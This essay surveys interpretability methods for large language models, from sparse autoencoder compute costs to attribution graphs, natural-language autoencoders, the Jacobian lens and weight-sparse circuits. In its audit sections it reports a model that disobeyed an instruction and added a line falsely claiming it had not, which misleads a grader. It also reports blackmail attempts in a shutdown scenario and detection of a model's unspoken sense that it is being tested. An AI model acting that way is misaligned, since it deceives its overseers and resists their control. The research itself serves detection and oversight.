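Training sparse autoencoders on every layer of a model that matches GPT-3 in ability could take far less compute than doing so for GPT-3 itself. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 dimensions wide, so training a million-latent dictionary for each layer would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 4 per cent of GPT-3's training compute. Google DeepMind has already trained smaller dictionaries on every layer of Gemma models of this size.

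Tracing computations across layers requires even more computing resources. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to later layers, so one for GPT-3 would need 4,656 decoder matrices instead of 96. With a million latents per layer, it would have 61 trillion weights. McDougall and colleagues kept compute roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only on the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

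### Storing the activations

Dictionary training needs a steady supply of vectors, which companies usually save to disk. At two bytes per number, the vectors for 16 billion tokens fill 393 terabytes for one layer of GPT-3 and 38 petabytes for all 96. At the four bytes that Lieberum and colleagues used, all 96 layers would fill 75 petabytes. Google DeepMind stored more than that for Gemma Scope 2, about 110 petabytes.

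Researchers can either store a language model's activations or run the model again for every dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. They also wanted to retrain dictionaries with different settings, which would have required more runs of the model if they hadn't stored the activations. Reading the data back can become a bottleneck, since one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B needs more than a gigabyte per second, so they had several training jobs share the same stream of data.

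Collecting the vectors from a very large model is a separate engineering problem. Fast software for running such models merges texts from many users and splits long ones into pieces, so the vectors come out mixed. Goodfire modified one of these programs to copy the vectors without slowing the model down and record which text and token each one belongs to. The modified program ran Kimi K2 Thinking at 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines collected 3 billion vectors from one layer in about six hours, which took up 33 terabytes after compression.

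### Skipping the zeros

The six-FLOP rule assumes that the computer carries out every multiplication, but nearly all of a dictionary's activations are zero. OpenAI wrote GPU programs, called sparse kernels, that skip most of the multiplications by zero.

A training step involves six large matrix multiplications. The first computes the latents, the second computes the reconstruction, and the other four compute gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the activations and the offset b. Only the first has to involve every latent, because finding the 32 largest outputs requires calculating all of them. The other five can use the active latents alone. In the limit of very few active latents, this saves five-sixths of the compute, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that the first multiplication then accounts for much of what remains. With the full saving, the million-latent budget for GPT-3 would fall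 from 2.4 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 13 per cent of the compute used to train the model.

Memory is a harder limit than arithmetic in some cases. OpenAI had to split its largest dictionary into 512 parts.

### Training with fewer bits

Training a dictionary takes memory for its weights and also for two running averages per weight, which the standard optimiser, Adam, keeps. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, Goodfire researcher chanind-goodfire tested eleven ways of storing these quantities with fewer bits, mostly on dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B.

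Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 made almost no difference to quality. Storing the running averages in 8 bits also looked harmless on a probing test with 113 yes-or-no tasks. But on the first tokens of a text, where Gemma's vectors are about 14 times as long as usual, the reconstruction error was 23 times as high as with full precision. Such tokens are a tiny fraction of the total, so the probing test did not reveal the problem, but they matter disproportionately because later attention heads depend on them.

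Most of the damage came from rounding. If the stored values are whole numbers, an update of 0.1 always rounds to zero, and a hundred such updates change nothing. Stochastic rounding rounds 0.1 up to 1 a tenth of the time and down to 0 otherwise, so small updates have the right effect on average. It reduced the error on the first tokens to about twice that of full precision, needed no extra memory, and increased training time by less than 2 per cent.

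This, along with recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, let chanind-goodfire train a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on a single H100 GPU that also held Gemma 2 2B. The run lasted only 200 steps, or about 800,000 tokens. It shows that a dictionary this large can be trained on one GPU, but the study measured quality only for dictionaries with at most half as many latents. The error on unusually large vectors also tended to grow with dictionary size.

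At the speed of that run, one GPU would take about 35 days to process 16 billion tokens. GPT-3's residual stream is 5.3 times as wide as Gemma 2 2B's, so each of its dictionaries would need several GPUs. If the speed per GPU stayed the same, a thousand H100s could train all 96 dictionaries in about 18 days, not counting the time to run GPT-3. They could do it faster with OpenAI's sparse kernels.

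### Whether compute is the obstacle

Training a sparse autoencoder with a million latents on each of the 96 layers of a GPT-3-sized model would take less than four times the compute that Google DeepMind spent on Gemma Scope. Any large AI company could afford this, and a well-funded research group probably could too if it used sparse kernels, so compute is not the main obstacle to training a first set. For GPT-3 itself, the obstacle is that OpenAI hasn't released the weights. For open models of similar size, it is more likely a lack of interest, because no one has much reason to pay for a full set before deciding how to use it. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder than about using existing ones on practical problems.

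The dictionaries also have to be readable, which training alone doesn't guarantee. Kruger released labels for 50 selected latents per layer of Gemma 4 31B, or 3,000 out of 2.6 million. With a million latents per layer, GPT-3 would have about 100 million to label. If a language model with 70 billion parameters reads and writes 5,000 tokens per label, labelling them all would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the compute used to train the dictionaries. Labelling is therefore also feasible, though a substantial share of the labels might be poor. OpenAI had difficulty with random activations in a GPT-4 dictionary 16 times as large as the ones proposed here.

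Compute becomes the obstacle if the dictionary has to include a separate latent for nearly everything the model has learned. At a billion latents per layer, training would take at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP even with sparse kernels, and probably much more because of the extra training data needed. By OpenAI's formula, such a dictionary would still leave a fifth to a quarter of the variance unexplained.

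## Tracing computations and reading activations in large models

Even with a dictionary for each of GPT-3's 96 layers, researchers would have to link the latents into circuits to explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic's attribution graphs try to do this for one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of undisclosed size.

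### A graph for one prompt

The method starts from a cross-layer transcoder, like the one Goodfire trained on GPT-2 small. The transcoder replaces every MLP to form a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents, and its replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The team used only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the easiest tokens. A transcoder with 30 million latents for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder.

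A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a corrected copy:

1. They run the original model and record what the transcoder misses in each MLP's output at each token. They add this back as a constant, called an error node.
2. They fix every attention head's shares at their values in that run.
3. They also fix the number by which each normalisation step divides the vector.

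The copy then gives exactly the original output, but this isn't evidence that the latents are right, because the error nodes add whatever the latents miss.

Each latent's direct contribution to a later one is then its activation times a weight, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' circuits. The graph has a node for every active latent, token, error and likely output, and an edge for every contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

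To find the important ones, the researchers convert the contributions entering each node into shares that sum to one, ignoring their signs, and multiply the shares along each path. Suppose an output gets 60 per cent of its input from latent X and 40 per cent from an error node, while X gets half of its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. The path from the tokens has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. The other 70 per cent starts at error nodes, which can't be traced further back because they have no inputs. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the traceable share was 61 per cent with a cross-layer transcoder and 37 per cent with a separate transcoder for each layer.

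Pruning the weak nodes typically makes a graph ten times smaller and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. People then read the example texts for the remaining latents and group latents with similar roles by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or through a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin.

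The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, latents for Dallas contribute to a group of latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" contribute to a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups then contribute to latents that raise the score of "Austin". In the direct route, the Dallas latents contribute straight to the Austin latents. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas group and activated latents for California in its place, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The Texas group therefore carries the intermediate step on this prompt, and later parts of the model can use the California latents in the same way.

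Such clear results are not typical. The companion study's team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the published diagrams leave out many nodes.

Researchers can check addition more thoroughly because they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see when each latent is active. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Haiku that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the latents for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 but kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the latents for the 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly separates the two kinds of path but doesn't predict every wrong answer.

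The researchers also found mistakes in their labels by checking them against the full set of sums. Using only example texts, they had thought that one latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They would have had no comparable full set of inputs for checking a latent for refusing a request.

### Does the original model compute the same way?

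Because the corrected copy matches the original output by construction, testing a graph requires changing the model and comparing the effects with the graph's estimates. Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents in the original model and measured how much later latents changed. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

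They also made the same change in the original model and the corrected copy. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed activations better.

The interventions in the case studies are more lenient. They usually change a group of latents at once, hold the attention patterns fixed, and use the range of layers where the effect is largest. They can confirm that Texas matters to the answer, but they don't test most of the individual edges.

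Cross-layer transcoders also simplify the computation in a way that may be misleading. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with separate transcoders contains a chain of seven steps, all through Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version replaces the chain with latents in the first layer that write directly to later layers, which makes the graph much easier to read. But in the graph made with separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark latents seem to reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model works like that, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it.

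The method fails on some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the model's behavior. For example, Haiku has latents that promote declining to answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question it should decline, a researcher has to know which inactive latents to add to the graph.

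### Explaining where attention goes

The most serious gap comes from holding the attention patterns fixed. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", an induction head completes it with "Sally". The graph shows information moving from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why the head attended there, which is what needs explaining. Researchers had already explained this behaviour in much smaller models by studying attention heads directly.

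The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, it chooses option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes many of their graphs "essentially useless".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. If the vector at each position is a sum of latent directions, the dot product of a head's query and key is a sum over pairs of latents:

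score = sum of aᵢ × aⱼ × (query direction of i · key direction of j)

Here aᵢ is the activation of latent i at the current position, and aⱼ is the activation of latent j at the earlier position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term should come from pairing a latent for "Aunt" at the end of the text with a latent for "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". Each term involves a pair of latents, so 100 active latents at each position give 10,000 terms for a single head and a single pair of positions. Several heads may also contribute to the same behavior, in which case the terms for any one head explain only part of it.

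Other groups can now apply attribution graphs to open models. The free software library *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, builds graphs from existing transcoders and lets users change latents to test them. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### From one prompt to all prompts

A model has far too many possible prompts for anyone to understand it one graph at a time. The transcoder's weights describe the model more generally, because the direct connection between two latents at the same token has the same strength V for every prompt. But millions of latents share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call these accidental connections interference.

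They filter out the interference by weighting each connection by how often its two latents coincide:

adjusted strength = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the earlier latent s and the later latent t, and E is the average over many tokens. If s and t are never active together, the numerator is zero and the connection disappears. The connection also disappears if s always prevents t from activating, even though that effect is real and may be important. The adjusted weights also depend heavily on the choice of text, and they leave out connections through attention heads.

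Restricting the analysis to latents active on sums gave a mostly readable addition circuit that covers all 10,000 prompts. Outside arithmetic, the researchers found most of the general connections hard to understand, perhaps partly because their latents are too specific. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve, so even a simple rule about when the model writes "during" would have to combine many latents.

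### Turning an activation into text

Much of the work on large models in 2026 has a narrower aim than tracing whole computations. Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it for dangerous or deceptive behaviour and publishes the results in a system card. An auditor may only need to know whether the model has recognised that it is being tested or is hiding a mistake.

A probe can answer such a question if the auditor has labelled examples to train it on. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, are more flexible, but they also need training questions with known answers. Sparse autoencoders can be trained without labelled examples, but someone still has to interpret their latents. Anthropic is still developing sparse autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June include a version that works on activations averaged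 over a whole turn of a conversation.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the latents with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second copy, cut off at the layer the vector came from, estimates the vector from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a small squared error between the estimate and the original, while ordinary training improves the second copy. After training, the reconstructed vectors explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance at one layer of Claude models, including Opus 4.6.

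This resembles the experiments that ran GPT-2 and Pythia on written explanations of their latents, but the score measures reconstructed variance rather than how well the model still predicts text. The score may also overstate the quality of the explanations, because the copy that rebuilds the vector contains the original model's early layers. A good summary of the input text could therefore produce a similar vector without revealing anything about the computation. Both copies first train on summaries written by another Claude model, and this training alone explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance.

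Further training made the explanations more informative on most tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. In one classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only a little, so the two copies do not seem to use a hidden code.

Many details in the explanations are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that true statements recurred across neighbouring tokens more often than false ones. They could establish this only for statements about the input, because there is no text against which to check statements about the model's internal reasoning.

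### Checking the explanations in an audit

The researchers therefore use the explanations as leads and look for other evidence. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language, often long before the model wrote in it. This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

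In another test, Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The written explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, which helped the researchers decide where to look. An attribution graph supported this and provided part of the mechanism, since latents for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original question.

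Researchers can also edit an explanation, rebuild the vector from both the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the model's activations. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation at one token made odd answers much more common. A similar edit that changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

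Anthropic mainly uses the method to detect when a model represents a situation as a test without writing that it does. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as positive if any explanation described an evaluation. This rule flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, whereas an error rate of 1 per cent per explanation would have flagged about 39 per cent of them. Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. Making test scenarios more realistic also lowered the share of transcripts flagged, as one would expect if the explanations reflect something real in the model.

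During the audit of the later Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Explanations from a natural-language autoencoder described the line as a way to mislead a grader. An auditor can act on that without understanding the rest of the model. However, the autoencoder covers only one layer, and it doesn't split that layer's activity into separate parts or trace how they interact.

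### Words the model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic published a way to read activations without training a second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, here giving how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The slopes depend on the text, so the researchers average them over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later positions:

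J = average of (change in final vector / change in earlier vector)

Multiplying an activation by J and then by the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding without J and works poorly in earlier layers.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions and got the intended answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

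The model seems to use the intermediate word before it has the answer, because exchanging the intermediate words took effect about 17 per cent earlier than exchanging the answers. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also compared the lens with probes, which they made for each hidden step by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split each probe into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder worked in 28 per cent of trials, or 6 per cent when they held the lens part fixed. A probe can therefore detect a concept accurately while mostly measuring activity that has little effect on the answer.

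The paper uses the name J-space for the activity that a few lens directions can represent, and compares it to the global workspace, a proposed brain mechanism that makes a small amount of information available to many processes. About 25 words are active in the J-space at a time, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in any layer. Removing the strongest ones ruined two-step reasoning but barely affected tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 was working on a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. According to a summary by Anthropic, most of what a language model does, including grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

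The lens is nevertheless useful for audits. In a scenario that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the prompt. Removing the directions for these words reduced how often the model wrote that the scenario was a test, from 71 to 3 per cent of runs, and raised blackmail attempts from none to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to the model's good behaviour, though the model still refused in most runs with the directions removed. The lens could miss misconduct that has become automatic, and it has no single direction for a concept whose name takes several tokens.

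The lens needs no dictionary, so building it for a model of GPT-3's size would take relatively little compute. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. For GPT-3, one table per layer would contain 14.5 billion numbers in total, fewer than a single dictionary with a million latents. Calculating the tables from 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would take roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or just over 1 per cent of GPT-3's training compute. The lens would let researchers read some of the intermediate steps in GPT-3's reasoning, but would probably leave at least 90 per cent of the variance in each layer unexplained.

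## Untangling a model through its weights

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the Jacobian lens work on the vectors that pass through a model. Two other approaches work on the weights that produce those vectors. A team at OpenAI trains new language models in which nearly every weight is zero, so there is less to untangle. Researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere take an ordinary trained model and split its weight matrices into simple parts.

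### Training with almost every weight at zero

Each MLP neuron in GPT-2 small reads all 768 numbers of the residual stream and writes to all of them, so the model can spread one concept over hundreds of numbers without needing extra connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) discouraged this by training models much like GPT-2, but with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept spread over hundreds of numbers, so training favours keeping each concept in one place.

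After every training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It still calculates an update for every weight, so a zeroed weight can return if its update makes it large enough to be among those kept. Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually reduces the number, usually over the first half of the run. A milder rule also sets about three-quarters of the activations to zero.

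Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. They were trained on 35 billion tokens of Python code written by versions of GPT-4, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code. A separate, dense table stores the odds of each token following the one before, so the sparse weights don't have to.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

To measure how tangled a model is, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In others, it has to tell a `for` loop from a `while` loop, or track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

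For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. The units are much finer than the attention heads in earlier circuits. A node is a single neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or one place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. The program gives every node a switch and adjusts the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of active nodes. It then takes the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of 86 per cent.

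The program uses mean ablation, which freezes each node outside the circuit at its average activation over the whole training distribution instead of setting it to zero. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template, which preserved the information that a name comes next. An average over all kinds of Python code preserves almost no information about the task, so the circuit itself has to identify the task from the input.

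By this measure, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss. Deleting only a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Gao and colleagues could both shrink the circuits and improve the predictions by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, since a wider model has more possible places for connections. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

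### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. By comparison, the 26 attention heads in GPT-2's indirect object circuit contain about 5 million weights, though choosing a quotation mark is easier than identifying an indirect object.

In Python, the string in a call such as `print("hello")` has to end with the same type of quotation mark it began with. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quote. One is active for both single and double quotes, and the other helps to produce a signal that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. In a later layer, one attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the signed signal as its value. The head's query at the end of the string is nearly constant, so it attends to whichever earlier token has the first neuron's signal, which is the opening quote. It then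 copies the signed value to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching closing quote.

This account includes where the head attends and why, which Anthropic's first attribution graphs had to leave out. It matches the model closely but not exactly. When the researchers fixed the query at a constant value on all training text, the model's loss rose about 18 per cent as much as when they removed the head's output.

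The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by following the weights, without choosing a task first. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested a related idea by having language models look for an explanation of each weight. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an explanation in sparse models, but not in dense models such as Pythia 70M.

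### A bracket counter that loses count

Another task is to end a list with one closing bracket, or with two if it is a list inside another list. The model does this by taking an average:

1. A value channel in layer 2 is active on every opening bracket.
2. Its attention head attends equally to all tokens so far, so its output is the share of them that are opening brackets. The model uses this as its measure of nesting depth.
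3. A head in layer 4 compares the measure with a threshold and raises the score of the double bracket if the measure is high enough.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. A flat list has one opening bracket, but if a comment before it contains another, the average could be 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model would close a second list that doesn't exist.

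Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the model made them. On long nested lists, the probability of the right answer fell along with the activation that represents depth. Someone could have thought of Wang and colleagues' test sentences without knowing their circuit, but it is harder to see how anyone would have guessed that a model gets the nesting depth wrong because a list is long. The team also found this failure in the complete model, so pruning can't have caused it.

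The short description leaves out parts of the model. The researchers removed a redundant attention layer and a late MLP by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. The parts they left out have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 283 for the parts they describe. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. They could give only a rough account of the circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

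### What pruning can invent

Mean ablation is a fairly mild test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports in an appendix that its circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, which substitutes values from other inputs instead of averages. In early experiments, the team found causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found more serious problems. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. The circuits were smaller than in a dense model on two of the three tasks, with a less consistent gain on the third. Drori then made up a task that no model has any reason to learn, continuing the text with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with an accuracy above 95 per cent.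 Choosing between "he" and "she", the real task, took about 10 nodes.

In another experiment, each sentence named two people and ended with a pronoun for the first, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model on sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the pruned circuits solved these by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. They failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81 per cent of those sentences right. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

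Drori blamed the pruning method, not necessarily sparse training. The problem may also be smaller in the original work, since Drori set removed nodes to zero to get smaller circuits and conceded that setting them to their averages might have given more faithful ones. But 16-fold smaller circuits are weaker evidence of a simple model if the pruning method can find small circuits for tasks the model never learned. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models at five levels of sparsity, with three random seeds each, and reaches the conclusion in its title.

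### The cost of scattered zeros

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Even when 99.9 per cent of a model's weights are zero, the hardware cannot skip them efficiently because of where they are placed.

Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion with its other units. In a sparse model, the nonzero weights are scattered through each matrix. A program can multiply whole blocks and waste nearly all the work on zeros, or pick out the nonzero weights and use the slower units. Gao and colleagues found the slower units more efficient only when fewer than about 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero. Current chips also support a regular pattern with two zeros in every four weights, but this can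 at most double the speed.

Another problem is that much of the work and memory in training stays dense. Choosing which connections to restore requires an update for every weight, including the zeros, and the optimiser keeps two running averages for each. The team expects better software to reduce the overhead but believes sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones, even on special chips, because wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space.

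This rules out sparse versions of the most capable models, but perhaps not of a model at GPT-3's level. The estimate that Barnett adopts implies that six years of better algorithms have cut the compute needed for GPT-3's abilities by a factor of 729. If so, a sparse model with those abilities, at a penalty of 100 to 1,000 times, would need between 14 and 137 per cent of the compute that GPT-3 originally took. A large company could easily pay for that. The calculation assumes that the penalty stays the same at a much larger scale, which no one has shown.

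Keeping the larger model understandable may be harder than paying for it. Gao and colleagues report difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights and was trained on a wide range of text, while their models were trained only on Python. Even in these small models, circuits for more complex tasks spread some concepts over several nodes that also serve other functions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, asked in a comment on Gao's forum post about the paper how the method would scale to circuits for high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

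Gao thinks a fully interpretable model of moderate size would be worth having even if no one ever trains a frontier model this way. In the post announcing the paper, he writes that understanding a GPT-3-level intelligence could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. More specifically, he and his team hope that sparse and dense models of all sizes learn some of the same circuit patterns, so that researchers could use a catalogue from a sparse model to decide what to look for in other models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need to train a new model a downside that his team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

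### Bridges to an existing model

A catalogue of shared patterns is useful only if the dense model has them. To connect sparse and dense models more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with an encoder and a decoder before every attention block and MLP. The encoder converts the dense model's vector into the sparse model's, and the decoder converts it back. Each encoder-decoder pair, called a bridge, works like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

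The training adds three requirements to ordinary next-token prediction. The translated vectors must be close to the real ones. A run that starts in the dense model and crosses to the sparse one must give nearly the same predictions as the dense model, and so must a run that crosses the other way. Ideally, any mixture of dense and sparse blocks would work, but a four-layer model has eight blocks, which allow 256 mixtures, so the team trained only on runs that cross once.

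They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model with two tasks. In a sparse model tied to it, they found the activation that distinguishes double from single quotes, set it to its single-quote value and used the bridges to translate that change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In the other task, the model should write a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. A translated change made a colon more likely after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

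These experiments show that some information in the sparse model corresponds to information that the dense model uses. They don't show that the dense model computes it with the same circuit, because the team changed one activation at a time and checked only the final answer. The team chose the activations by hand and calls the results preliminary. To use bridges on frontier models with less compute, the team suggests training a sparse model only on a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal.

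### Splitting weights that already exist

Parameter decomposition starts with a dense model and aims to split its weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one token. Lee Sharkey, one of its developers, describes it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* as a sort of "unmerging", as though the model had been made by adding together a collection of small specialised networks.

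The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, came out in early 2025. Each component was a full set of weights, as large as the whole model, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a method that takes less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

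W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Subcomponent i measures how much of the direction vᵢ is in its input and adds that amount of the direction uᵢ to the output. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms in superposition.

A matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, and the training objective has to select one that reflects how the model works. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every subcomponent an importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 at each token. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number mᵢ:

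W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + mₙuₙvₙᵀ, with gᵢ ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1

An essential subcomponent has an importance of 1 and stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can be set to any strength from zero to full. The model's predictions should stay the same for every permitted combination of strengths, and the importances should be as low as possible.

This has to hold for every choice because the effects of subcomponents can cancel. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removes everything at once would treat both as irrelevant. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so parameter decomposition has to count both as important. One of its developers suggested in a reply to Drori that pruning produces false circuits for this reason, by removing sets of nodes whose effects happen to cancel.

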